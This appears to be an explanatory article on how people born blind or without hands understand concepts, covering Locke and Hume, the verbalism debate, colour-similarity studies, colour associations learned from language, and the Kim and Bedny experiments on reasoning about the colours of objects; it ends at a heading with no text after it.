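# What people born blind or without hands show about concepts and the body

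## Why people born blind or without hands test theories of concepts

People blind from birth know and use the word "red" without ever having seen the color, and people born without hands know and use the word "hammering" without ever having held a hammer in a hand. Psychologists study them to find out what they understand by these words and how closely it matches what everybody else understands.

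In this literature, a concept is what a person knows about a kind of thing, a property or an action, and uses to sort things, draw inferences and understand words. Someone with the concept of a lemon can pick one out, expects it to taste sour and can follow a recipe that calls for two. Much of that knowledge came through the eyes, tongue and hands. According to embodied theories, the concept still consists at least partly of this sensory and motor experience, which the brain reactivates when the person thinks of lemons. If these theories are right, people who have lacked one kind of experience all their lives should have different concepts wherever that experience would have contributed to them.

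### Scarlet and the trumpet

In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), Locke divided ideas into simple and complex. He argued that a definition can convey a complex idea by naming its parts, but a simple idea, such as that of red, has no parts and can reach the mind only through the sense suited to it. A person who has never received it that way "can never come to know the signification of that word", whatever other words are used to explain it. Locke described a studious blind man who, after much reading and questioning, announced that he now understood what scarlet was and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

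Locke thought that words could give someone a complex idea of a thing they had never encountered, provided they already had all the simple ideas in it. A blind man can therefore learn what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape. He can also understand motion, which is perceived by touch as well as by sight. But he cannot learn what a picture or a rainbow is, because he lacks the idea of colour. So Locke expected blind people to lack only the ideas that depend on light or colour, which are perceived by sight alone.

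Hume used the same case in his *Enquiry* of 1748 to argue that all ideas are copies of impressions, his word for the lively perceptions of sensing and feeling. His evidence was that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas belonging to it. "A blind man", he wrote, "can form no notion of colours". He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea that did not come from an impression, then offered an example himself. A man shown every shade of blue but one, in order from dark to light, will notice the gap and, Hume thought, fill it from his own imagination. Hume set this exception aside as too singular to change the rule, but it is still awkward for his theory because the man gets to the missing shade from its relations to the shades next to it.

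These are thought experiments with an anecdote attached, and thought experiments can also reach the opposite conclusion. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) quotes the Andalusian scholar Ibn Tufayl, who in the 12th century imagined a clever child, born blind, who learns his city by heart and knows its colours only from what people tell him. When the child gains sight, he walks through the town and finds that the colours fit the descriptions and nothing contradicts what he had believed. He gains a new visual world and great joy.

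Part of this disagreement is about the word "idea". Locke used "the idea of red" to mean something very close to the sensation, and he insisted that a blind man could master the physics of light without getting any closer to having that idea. Experiments on concepts are unlikely to overturn this, but they can test his further claim that without the sensation, the word has no meaning for the person. Someone who has never had the sensation of scarlet might still know that scarlet is a kind of red, that it is closer to orange than to green, and that paint can change a scarlet object's color.

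### The charge of verbalism

In the 20th century, teachers began to share the philosophers' doubt. DeMott, in *Verbalism and Affective Meaning* (1969), traces this worry to the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth, who in 1932 read 40 words to 39 blind pupils and asked them to name a quality of each. Pupils born blind named visual qualities in 48 per cent of their answers, many of them from stock pairings such as green and grass, or coal and black. Cutsforth wondered why children who could hear and touch well would use "green" at all. By 1951 he was calling such talk meaningless and warning that it would leave blind children with poorly organised thinking. The use of words for which the speaker has no sensory counterpart was called verbalism.

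This is weak evidence that the words are meaningless. A child who answers "green" to "grass" has learned that the two words go together, but the answer doesn't show what else the child knows about green. The finding also held up poorly when Carson Nolan repeated the experiment in 1960 and got far fewer visual answers. In 1963, Randall Harley used a different main measure of verbalism, counting cases in which a child could define a word but could not identify the object when given it. That measures how many objects a child has handled, not whether the child's words mean anything.

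The question mattered to schools, because if visual words are meaningless to blind children, teachers should eliminate them and train touch and hearing instead. Paul Dokecki objected in 1966 that words draw much of their meaning from other words, and that blind people can learn meanings this way too. On his view, a blind child who loses visual vocabulary loses something useful. DeMott contrasted two accounts of how words get meaning, by association with things or by association with other words. Current theories of concepts still differ over a more elaborate version of that choice.

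### What embodied theories claim, and what they predict

The central idea today is simulation. *Embodied Semantics* (Casasanto, 2022) presents the hypothesis that part of a word's meaning is a simulation of the thing it refers to, carried out in the systems that support perception, action and emotion. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) explains that the mind recombines parts of past experience to suit the occasion, so a simulation need not replay an actual memory. This is how people can think about dragons.

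Theories of concepts differ in how large a role they give simulation, and *Coming of age* (Meteyard, Rodriguez Cuadrado and colleagues, 2012) places them on a continuum from strongly embodied to completely unembodied. The labels are imprecise. Tirado (2018) defines weak embodiment as the view that cognition requires some sensorimotor activation and strong embodiment as the view that cognition cannot occur without it, but taken literally, both definitions make activation a requirement. It is clearer to distinguish the theories by whether they treat experience as necessary. A strong theory holds that nobody can have a concept without the relevant experience, while a weak one holds that experience contributes to the concept in people who have had it, and that others may have the concept without it.

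Ostarek and Bottini describe a range of theories. In Friedemann Pulvermüller's theory, nerve cells that are repeatedly active together become linked. When a child hears "kick" while kicking, the cells for the word and the cells for the leg movement join into one assembly. From then on, the word automatically activates the movement circuits as part of being understood. In Lawrence Barsalou's looser theory, people build simulations from stored aspects of experience, and the context determines which aspects they call up. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza hold that concepts are abstract symbols in contact with the sensory and motor systems. On their view, a concept may be poorer without that contact, but it survives. In fully amodal theories (those in which concepts are tied to no particular sense), at the far end of the range, the senses deliver information, the mind transcribes it into an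 abstract code, and thinking uses only that code.

A strong theory implies that the woman who has never seen red has a missing or badly distorted concept of red, and will therefore misjudge colours. It also implies that the man who has never held a hammer will have trouble understanding "hammering" or recognising what other people's hands are doing. A weak theory allows both of them working concepts, though perhaps ones that are slower to use or less detailed. If concepts are abstract, both people should have ordinary concepts as long as they get enough information in some other way.

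That last condition matters for interpreting the results. A blind person who has never been told the colour of a certain bird will not know it, whatever concepts are made of. A difference between blind and sighted people may therefore come from missing information, and such a difference is compatible with an amodal theory.

### What a natural experiment can rule out

Researchers have tried to settle the matter with ordinary volunteers, but Ostarek and Bottini say that much of the resulting evidence fits both sides. In one well-known task, people read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky and then recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are spread. They may have pictured the bird as they read, but noting "wings spread" in some abstract form would also speed them up.

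The causes of development are even harder to separate. Almost all children grow up with sights, sounds, gravity, language and other people all at once, and Bedny and Saxe point out that this makes it hard to tell which kind of experience produces which ability. Researchers cannot ethically deprive a child of one kind to find out, but they can compare people born blind or without hands with people who have had the experience they lack. These cases are called natural experiments because the experience was missing without any researcher removing it.

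One clear case of a person who has a typical concept but has never had a particular experience is enough to show that the experience is not necessary for that concept. An atypical concept is weaker evidence that the experience is necessary, because the person may have missed other things too. A blind child cannot follow another person's gaze, see a facial expression or notice two people hugging across the room, and any of these might explain a difference that at first seems to come from the missing sensation.

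If people who lack an experience still have a typical concept, the concept doesn't require that experience, but people who have had the experience may still use it. A sighted shopper who wonders whether limes are darker than lemons may well picture both, while a blind shopper may answer correctly from what people have said. The blind shopper's success shows that the question can be answered without picturing anything, but not how the sighted shopper answered it. Ostarek and Bottini separate three hypotheses about simulation, such as picturing a lime: it may be strictly necessary for understanding, it may be dispensable but contribute to understanding in people who have it, or it may contribute in no one. Typical concepts in people without the experience are evidence against the first hypothesis but don't distinguish between the other two. To do that, researchers have to disrupt simulation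 in people who can simulate, for example by filling their view with meaningless patterns while they answer questions about words.

Defenders of strong embodiment can also reply that another sense has made up for the missing experience. This reply works quite well for hands. A man born without them has watched other people hammer all his life, so if he understood hammering well, that would show that he does not need to have done it by hand, but he might still need to have seen it done. The reply is much weaker for colour, because only sight gives direct experience of it. Ostarek and Bottini therefore treat colour as the stricter test, as Locke's reasoning had also suggested. It is still not perfectly strict, because a blind person could link colours to private stand-ins from the other senses, as Locke's blind man did when he likened scarlet to the sound of a trumpet.

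### Who takes part

"Congenitally blind" means blind from birth, with at most minimal perception of light. The timing matters because a person who lost her sight at ten may remember what red looks like. Studies use slightly different definitions. DeMott, for example, included anyone who was blind before the age of one.

The cause of blindness also matters, because brain damage could impair language or memory directly, making it unclear whether an unusual answer came from a lack of sight. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, therefore included only people whose blindness came from the eyes or the optic nerve. Of their 25 blind participants, 18 had retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina in babies born early, and nine could perceive a little light.

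Few people are born blind or without hands, and fewer still have no other disability. Campbell, Righter and colleagues studied 15 blind infants and toddlers in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*. Scarcity can also distort comparisons. DeMott found his blind pupils through a residential school, while most of the sighted pupils lived at home, so he could not fully separate the effects of blindness from those of living at school.

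"People born without hands" here means people whose upper limbs have been absent or severely shortened since birth. The medical literature calls these conditions dysplasia, dysmelia or aplasia. Some of these people have rudimentary or displaced hands. They are hard to recruit in large numbers. One person may be enough to refute a claim of strict necessity, but a small sample can easily miss a modest difference between two groups, so it is weak evidence that the groups do not differ.

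### Comparing two people's concepts

When people define a word, they leave out most of what they know about it. As Bedny and colleagues note, people are more likely to mention that a zebra has stripes than that it has a mouth. Someone who omits a fact may not know it, or may think it too obvious to mention. Many researchers therefore ask people to rate how similar in meaning the words in every possible pair from a set are, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings fill a matrix with a row and a column for each word. The pattern of which words a person judges more or less alike is the similarity structure of the set.

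Researchers commonly compare two such matrices with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). They rank the pairs by similarity for each group and check how well the two rankings agree. Four verbs make six pairs, few enough to work through by hand. The ranks below are invented, with 1 for the pair judged most alike.

| Pair | Rank in group A | Rank in group B | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
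| glance – peek | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| stare – gaze | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| glance – stare | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| glance – gaze | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| peek – stare | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| peek – gaze | 6 | 5 | 1 |

With *n* pairs and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1), where *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 4 and *n* is 6, so ρ = 1 − (6×4)/(6×35) = 0.89. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Because ρ depends only on the order, it would be the same if group B had rated every pair one point higher.

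Sighted people never agree completely with one another, so whether 0.89 is high depends on how closely they do agree. Bedny and colleagues therefore collected ratings from a separate, larger sighted group and compared both their blind and their sighted participants with it. If blindness changes the meanings, the blind participants' ratings should differ more from that group's than the sighted participants' ratings do. The team compared each participant as well as the group averages, because averaging can hide much of the disagreement among individuals.

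Similarity ratings still measure only part of what a person knows. Someone could sort mammals as a zoologist would without knowing what any of them eats.

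## How people born blind relate colours to one another

The similarities between colours form a ring, the colour circle that goes back to Newton. Red shades into orange, orange into yellow, and so on through green and blue to violet, which is close to red again. Since the 1970s psychologists have asked people blind from birth which colours are alike. Some reproduce the ring almost as well as sighted people do, but others do not come close.

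### From ranked pairs to a circle

Each participant judges the similarity of every pair of colour names, which makes 36 pairs for nine names. A statistical procedure called multidimensional scaling then turns the judgements into a map, where each colour is a point and colours the person finds more alike lie closer together.

Four colours are enough to show how a ring can emerge from similarity judgements. In an invented example, someone's judgements amount to a distance of 1 between red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, and a distance of 1.41 between red and green and between yellow and blue. The colours won't fit on a line, because with red at 0 and yellow at 1, green has to be at 0 or 2 to be one unit from yellow, and neither position is 1.41 from red. They do fit on a flat sheet, with red at (0, 0), yellow at (1, 0), green at (1, 1) and blue at (0, 1). Neighbouring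 colours are then 1 apart, and opposite colours are √2, or about 1.41, apart. The colours form a square whose corners lie on a circle, although the procedure used only the six distances and had no information about the spectrum.

Green could just as well have gone to (1, −1), and red could have started anywhere on the sheet. The map has no true top or bottom, and its mirror image fits equally well.

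Real judgements never fit a map exactly, so the program moves the points until the mismatch is as small as possible. Researchers then calculate how much of the variation in the judgements the map accounts for. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (Marmor, 1978), a line accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in sighted participants' judgements, a flat map for 79 per cent, and maps in three and four dimensions for 81 and 83 per cent. Marmor used flat maps because adding a second dimension improved the fit much more than adding a third or fourth.

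### Six blind adults, then sixteen

Marmor describes early results that Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper presented at a conference in 1975. The 14 sighted participants and the 11 colour-blind ones produced the ring. Six adults blind from birth produced two loose clusters, one of red, orange, yellow and gold and the other of the cool colours, and differed a lot among themselves. People seemed able to learn from talk that some colours are warm and others cool, but not much more.

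Marmor wanted to know whether people who lose their sight later in life resemble those born blind or those who can see. She tested three groups of 16 college students from the New York area. The early-blind group was totally blind by six months of age, the late-blind group had lost their sight at around 15, and the third group could see. Average verbal IQ was almost the same in all three. Participants got the 36 pairs on cards, in type or braille, and Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through grey into black. They sorted the cards into piles from most to least similar and then ordered the cards within each pile, which gave a complete ranking.

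All three groups produced the colour ring. The early-blind group's ring differed from the others in that gold and yellow were swapped, as were purple and violet. Marmor hadn't expected this, given the earlier findings.

The group map leaves out a lot of individual variation, though. Marmor calculated how much of each participant's ranking their group's map explained. It explained more than half for all 16 sighted students, 15 of the 16 late-blind students and only seven of the 16 early-blind students. In the early-blind group, the fit ranged from 8 to 83 per cent, so the best was well above the worst fit among the sighted, which was 66 per cent.

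A participant whose own ranking fits the ring at 83 per cent must know most of it, so for some participants at least, the ring is not a product of averaging one person's knowledge that red is near orange with another's that green is near blue. People also don't seem to have just recited the rainbow. Ten of the early-blind students said they had not thought of the spectrum, and their map was no worse than that of the five who said they had used it. A person who knew only the rainbow's order would also have reason to put red and violet at opposite ends of a line, but in the ring they are close together.

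Some of the spread probably has little to do with colour. Ranking 36 cards consistently is hard, and students with higher verbal IQs fitted their group's map better. The correlation was 0.65 in the early-blind group and 0.76 even among the sighted.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because a sample of six could easily include few of the people who know the colour ring well. About 45 per cent of random samples of six from Marmor's early-blind group would include two or fewer of the seven people whose answers closely fitted the ring.

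Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found that every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. Another participant, a rod monochromat, whose eyes register light and dark but no hues, ranked the colour names in a way that came fairly close to the normal ranking. This is a single case, but it suggests that blind people lack some information about colours as well as the sensation of them, because a rod monochromat can see which things other people are pointing at when they talk about colours.

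More recent work mostly supports Marmor. In his doctoral thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour* (2017), Saysani obtained a near-circular map from people born blind and another from people who had lost their sight later. Both groups also sorted less basic, descriptive colour terms appropriately. Saysani and his supervisors, Michael and Paul Corballis, published a study with similar results in 2018.

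Marmor's early-blind students said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about rubies and sunsets, and from a lot of advice on how to dress to please sighted people. She added that ordinary English contains many clues. People say "bluish green" but not "bluish yellow", and a dictionary she consulted described yellow as somewhat less red than orange. Someone who knew enough of these clues could work out much of the colour ring.

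### Heavy red and cold blue

People also link colours to other properties, such as weight. Most people, if made to choose, say that red is heavier than yellow. This may be because seeing red and feeling a weight have something in common in the brain. The link may instead come from what people know and say about colours, in which case a blind person could learn it too. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 people in Italy and Belgium who had lost their sight before the age of three and had no memory of colour, and 46 sighted people, each matched to a blind participant for sex, age, education and language.

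Both groups chose red more often than chance, but sighted people did so more often than blind people. The test statistics correspond to 42 of the 46 sighted people and 31 of the 46 blind people, where guessing would give about 23. The team also asked everyone whether a boulder is sour or sweet. By the same calculation, 38 blind people and 32 sighted people said sour, a difference that could be due to chance. So the blind participants don't seem to have been less willing to engage with strange questions.

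Barilari and colleagues conclude that people can acquire the link without seeing colours, probably through language, and that seeing them may strengthen it. The second conclusion is less secure because each person answered only one either/or question about colour. The result can't show whether blind people hold the link more weakly or whether fewer of them have come across it.

In 2021, Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. Some blind participants' ratings closely resembled those of sighted people, but others' did not. In *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021) reanalysed the data and found agreement of 0.35 within the blind group and 0.49 within the sighted group, on a measure where 1 means everyone gave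 the same ratings. But when they gave the same scales to 100 sighted American students online, agreement was only 0.27. How and where people take the test evidently affects agreement a lot, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the blind group's disagreement to blindness.

Their main question was whether someone could learn that blue is cold just from the way words occur together. To find out, they used word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 300 of them here, that a program gives to a word while learning to predict which words turn up near it. Words that occur in similar company get similar lists. Subtracting the list for "cold" from the list for "hot" gives a direction from cold to hot, and the cosine of the angle between that direction and the list for "blue" shows how far blue leans towards hot:

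cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**)

The values computed from embeddings trained on American fiction predicted people's ratings. When a colour's value on a scale rose by one standard deviation, sighted people's ratings rose by 0.68 of a standard deviation and blind people's by 0.46. Embeddings trained on transcribed speech predicted the ratings least well, possibly because fiction more often describes people as green with envy or blue with cold.

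The program predicted about as well after the team deleted every sentence that mentioned a colour and a quality together and trained it again. Its predictions got much worse when the team deleted sentences containing words that link the two, such as "snow" for white and cold or "banana" for yellow and ripe. Students had supplied these linking words when asked to name, for instance, something red and fast. Van Paridon and Lupyan report in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* that deleting the sentences with linking words removed 31 per cent of the text. Deleting the nearest neighbours of the words in question removed 80 per cent but harmed the predictions less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result. They also tracked the training sentence by sentence and found that a line about cold seaside air, which mentioned no colour, helped to move "blue" towards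 "cold".

English prose therefore contains this information, and a fairly simple program can extract it, but that doesn't show that blind people learn it the same way. If they did, one might expect people who read more fiction to give ratings closer to those of the fiction-trained program. Among the 100 sighted students, those who read more fiction did not. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that the students may have shared too much language and culture for extra reading to make a detectable difference.

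Blind people can also associate colours with things they have handled or tasted. Someone who knows that lemons are yellow and has bitten into one has a reason to call yellow sour. In *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, Wang and Chuo (2026) gave six young people with congenital visual impairment things to touch, smell and listen to for each of nine colours, and collected the adjectives they used. The participants described white as "soft" and "plump". However, the researchers had chosen a marshmallow to represent white, so the study shows how such a link could form but is poor evidence that blind people already have it.

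Colour-blind people are an intermediate case, because they see colours but have never seen some of them as others do. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021), in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, asked 64 red-green colour-blind men and 66 other men which of 20 emotions they associated with each of 12 colours. About half the men read the names of the colours and the rest saw patches. The colour-blind men's associations correlated with the other men's at 0.82 for names and 0.80 for patches, and severity of colour blindness made no difference. The only sign of an effect was that names and patches led to slightly more consistent answers in men with normal colour vision. However, many colour-blind men can tell some reds from some greens, so studying them is a much weaker test than studying people born blind.

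### Which colour is which

Suppose a blind woman's ranking matches the sighted one perfectly. Does she mean by "red" what sighted people mean?

Her ranking alone can't show whether she puts each colour name in the right place on the ring. On a ring of radius *r*, each colour sits at some angle θ, and the straight-line distance between two colours is 2*r* sin(|θ₁ − θ₂|/2). This distance depends only on the difference between the angles, so rotating or flipping the whole ring leaves every distance unchanged. Nine evenly spaced colours therefore have 18 arrangements with the same distances. The woman might have every name one place out, with "red" where orange belongs and "orange" where gold belongs, and still give flawless answers. Marmor printed all her maps with violet near the top left and red near the top right, but she chose that orientation to make them easier to compare.

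Real colours aren't evenly spaced around the colour circle, which rules out some ways of rearranging them. Marmor's nine colours include two pairs of near neighbours, gold with yellow and purple with violet, and moving every colour round by one place would leave neither pair in closely spaced positions. But a flip would keep both pairs close. If turquoise stays where it is and green swaps with blue, yellow with purple, gold with violet and orange with red, all the neighbours are still neighbours and the two close pairs have changed places.

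Only finer differences, such as lightness, rule that out. Among the patches that Jonauskaite and colleagues used as the best examples of each colour, yellow had a lightness of 8 and purple 4, on a scale where their white was 9.5 and their black 1.5. A person who knew that the best yellows are much lighter than the best purples couldn't confuse the two. So if a set of colours is uneven, relations alone can in principle determine which colour is which. In practice the judgements would have to be very precise, and Marmor's early-blind group, taken together, put gold and yellow in the wrong order.

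Knowing the colours of a few objects is an easier way to settle which colour sits where on the ring. If the woman knows that ripe lemons are yellow, that fixes yellow's position and rules out every turn of the ring, leaving only the flip that keeps yellow in place. If she also knows that blood is red, that rules out the remaining flip. She learned both facts from other people's words, but she can find a lemon by touch and smell, so her "yellow" is tied to something in the world as well as to other colour words.

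Links to temperature can help in the same way if they differ from colour to colour. Links to emotions are less useful, because each colour goes with several emotions and many emotions go with several colours, as the review *Do we feel colours?* found. Links to musical pitch are also limited. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people born blind matched tones to colour names much as sighted people did, except that they did not distinguish red from green.

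Marmor made a related distinction between knowing how a word relates to other words and knowing which things it applies to. She thought people born blind could master the first but not the second, so that if they gained sight, they couldn't point to the things that colour names refer to. That is too pessimistic, because a woman who gained sight could recognise a lemon by touch and know that she was looking at yellow. Ibn Tufayl's child similarly found his city's colours to be as people had described them. While the woman is still blind, though, she can't sort unfamiliar shirts by colour.

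### Mary and what red looks like

Someone born blind who arranges all the colour names correctly may still not know what red looks like. The best-known argument about this gap is by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who in 1982 imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She studies colour vision through books and a black-and-white screen until she knows every physical fact about it, including which wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, what they do to the eye and brain, and why people then say "red". Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves the room and sees a tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

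Philosophers have disputed nearly every step of the argument. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining or recognising red, but learns no new fact. Others hold that she comes to know a fact she already knew in a new way. Daniel Dennett denied that she would learn anything. In his version, her captors try to trick her with a blue banana, and she recognises the trick at once because she knows so much about how colours affect her. Jackson later gave up his own conclusion.

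Whether all facts are physical makes little difference to the study of concepts. Before she opened the door, Mary already had the concept of red in the sense that matters for these experiments. She understood the word, could draw inferences from it and could pick out red things with an instrument. If she did gain something by seeing red, no similarity ranking would have revealed that she had lacked it. The students in Marmor's study knew far less than Mary, who had also seen black, white and grey, but even a perfect ring from one of them would not show whether that student knew how red looks.

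Colour-blind people show the same gap. In Shepard and Cooper's study, they produced a full ring from colour names, but when they saw the actual colours, the ring collapsed along the red–green direction. Saysani found the same collapse in people with severe red-green colour blindness. When the names were printed on the cards, the map widened. The colours were the same, but people could now also use what they knew about the words.

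People who have never seen colours seem to be aware that colour is different for them than for people who have. *Non-visual colour* is based on interviews with 11 people, two of them blind from birth. Those who had once seen colours could remember them, and some could still picture them. For those who never had, colour was more abstract and mattered less in their private lives, though it helped them take part in the sighted world. They still preferred some colours to others.

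## How people born blind reason about the colours of objects

A person can know that yellow is close to orange without knowing which things are yellow, and can know that bananas are yellow without ever using that fact. In *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) tested whether colour affects how people born blind compare objects when nobody mentions colour.

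The researchers named three objects at a time and asked participants which was the odd one out. The American Scholar's *Describing a Visual World Without Vision* gives the example of a banana, a pineapple and a lime. Someone going by colour would drop the lime, while someone going by taste might drop the banana, because the other two are tart. The researchers scored the similarity of two objects by how often participants kept them together across many trios. If banana and pineapple appeared together in ten trios and participants kept them together in seven, their similarity would be 0.7. Participants never had to give a reason, so the researchers could look afterwards for signs that colour had influenced their choices.

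Connolly and colleagues compared how blind and sighted people judged the similarity of fruit and vegetables, which colour helps to tell apart, and of household items, many of which come in any colour. The two groups' judgements overlapped heavily. Colour did not affect how either group judged household items, but it did affect how sighted participants judged fruit and vegetables, with no such effect among blind participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that most of the blind participants could name the colours accurately. The difference between the groups remained when Connolly and colleagues included only the blind participants who could do so.

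Connolly and colleagues called this sort of colour knowledge "merely stipulated". On this view, a blind person accepts other people's word that bananas are yellow, but the fact doesn't otherwise affect how she thinks about bananas. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it tested only one kind of judgement. Colour isn't much use to a blind shopper, who finds bananas by shape and smell. Sighted people also ignored the colours of household items, though they must know many of them. To find out whether blind people can use what they know about colour, researchers have to ask questions whose answers depend on it.

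### Bananas, school buses and stop signs

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, put such questions to 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults. They first tested factual knowledge by asking participants to name a common colour for each of 54 objects. These were natural things, such as lemons, artefacts whose colour matters to their function, such as stop signs, and artefacts whose colour doesn't, such as cars.

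The team measured agreement within each group as the chance that two answers drawn at random would match:

*D* = Σ*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of answers and *n*ᵢ is the number of times the group gave each colour word. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that half of the blind participants and nearly all of the sighted ones said bananas were yellow. If ten out of 20 one-word answers are "yellow", *D* is 0.24 when the other ten are all different and 0.47 when they are all the same. If everyone says "yellow", *D* is 1.

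The blind group agreed less than the sighted group on all three kinds of object, by a similar margin on each. The gap appeared for stop signs and other artefacts whose colour serves a purpose, as well as for things like cars, which have no single right colour.

People born blind can't reliably learn the usual colours of objects from conversation, because sighted people seldom say that a banana is yellow and are more likely to mention its colour when it is green. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that most blind people do know that school buses are yellow. Presumably people mention the colour of school buses more often.

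### Will the next one be the same colour?

Kim and colleagues then asked participants to rate, from 1 (not likely) to 7 (very likely), how likely it was that two lemons picked at random would be the same colour, or two cars, or two stop signs. Participants could answer without knowing the colour itself. Someone who believes that lemons are purple can still expect the next lemon to be purple, if she has some idea of why lemons have a colour.

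For familiar objects, people could answer partly from memory, having heard about one friend's red car and another's blue one. In a second experiment, the team therefore used 15 invented objects. Participants imagined exploring a remote island whose civilisation nobody had documented. One object there, in Barratt's account, was an "enly", a green gem that the islanders used for power. The team asked how likely it was that the next enly would be the same colour. Participants had never heard of an enly, so they could not answer from memory, but someone who thinks that gems get their colour from what they are made of would expect another green one.

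Barratt also describes the "kanpa", a yellow device for spraying odourless chemicals in the home. A careful participant might ask whether the yellow is decoration, in which case the next kanpa could be blue, or a warning about a chemical people can't smell, in which case every kanpa should be yellow.

The table gives ratings for a typical participant and a typical object, calculated from the statistical models that Kim and colleagues fitted to the answers.

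| Kind of object | Real, sighted | Real, blind | Invented, sighted | Invented, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural things | 6.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Artefacts whose colour matters to their function | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Other artefacts | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Blind and sighted people both expected natural things of the same kind to match in colour, and expected artefacts to match mainly when the colour served a function. With real objects, the one clear difference was that sighted people were more confident about two lemons than about two stop signs, while blind people were equally confident about both. With invented objects, where sighted people could not rely on visual memories, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

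Blind people might have given natural things high ratings just because they think of them as more uniform than artefacts in every way. To check this, the team also asked how likely two people picked at random were to do the same thing with an object. On this question the pattern reversed, by about as much among blind participants as among sighted ones. Both groups expected people to do the same thing with a car, but not with a leaf.

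Sorting artefacts into two kinds is a little crude, because colour matters more to some than to others. The researchers therefore had 20 other people rate how important colour was to the function of each of the 20 real artefacts. The more important an artefact's colour was rated, the more both groups expected two examples of it to match in colour. The correlation was 0.60 for blind participants and 0.55 for sighted ones.

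### Why carrots are orange

In the third experiment, participants explained why objects have the colours they do. Their answers were between one and 165 words long. Four coders, who had not been told which group each answer came from, sorted the answers by type, and an answer could count under more than one. For example, one participant's answer about wedding dresses counted as both convention and taste, because it mentioned tradition and the association of white with purity, then added that anyone who wanted a sickly green dress could have one.

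Barratt reports that, for natural things, about a third of each group said that the colour just is that way, and a similar share described a process, such as photosynthesis turning plants green. For artefacts whose colour has no function, both groups commonly cited somebody's taste (64 per cent in one group and 44 per cent in the other). When the colour had a function, about half of each group cited convention, and a quarter said that it made the object easier to see.

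A blind person could be wrong about an object's colour and still explain it sensibly. One blind participant said that polar bears are black because black absorbs heat and keeps them warm, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022). Half of the blind participants in one study didn't call polar bears white. The participant who called them black knew that dark surfaces warm up more than pale ones and that an animal's colour can help it survive, which is more than the stock word pairings that critics of "verbalism" had expected.

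Kim and colleagues conclude that blind and sighted people share an intuitive theory of colour, an everyday causal understanding that they can apply to new cases. In this theory, natural things get their colour from what they are and how they grow. People choose the colours of artefacts, but have less freedom when the colour serves a function. Marina Bedny, the senior author, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021) that this reverses Locke's intuition, because conversation conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts.

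A blind participant could have answered the question about the enly without any thought about causes, by noticing that people speak of gems of one sort as having one colour and applying the same rule. Using invented objects rules out memory of the object itself, but not this kind of generalisation. The answers about invented artefacts are harder to explain this way, because all the devices were unfamiliar, whether or not their colour mattered, and participants had to take account of what each was for. Participants' explanations also fit the causal account, though people can give a good reason for an answer they reached in another way.

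### Blueberries and redder reds

Blueberries are blue outside and whitish inside, but people call them blue. In *Why blueberries are blue*, Kim and Bedny asked whether blind people understand which of an object's colours counts as its colour. They described invented objects that had one colour inside and another outside, or one in daylight and another at night, and had 20 people born blind and 15 sighted people choose between the two colour words. Both groups normally chose the outside colour and the daytime colour, but they chose the night-time colour if the object was meant for use at night.

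The blind participants evidently considered when someone would be looking at the object, although they would never see it themselves. If they had treated colour words as arbitrary labels, they would have had no reason to switch.

In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, Bedny and Kim again tested 20 blind and 15 sighted adults, who rated how natural colour comparisons sounded. It sounds natural to say that one red fruit is redder than another, but odd to say that it is redder than a blue one. As the title indicates, a red or a purple can be "redder", but a blue can't. To judge these sentences, people need to know which colours contain some red, and that depends on how colours are arranged on the colour circle. Both studies had small groups and appeared as short conference abstracts, so they are weaker evidence than the 2021 paper.

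### How many colours a fairy tale book has

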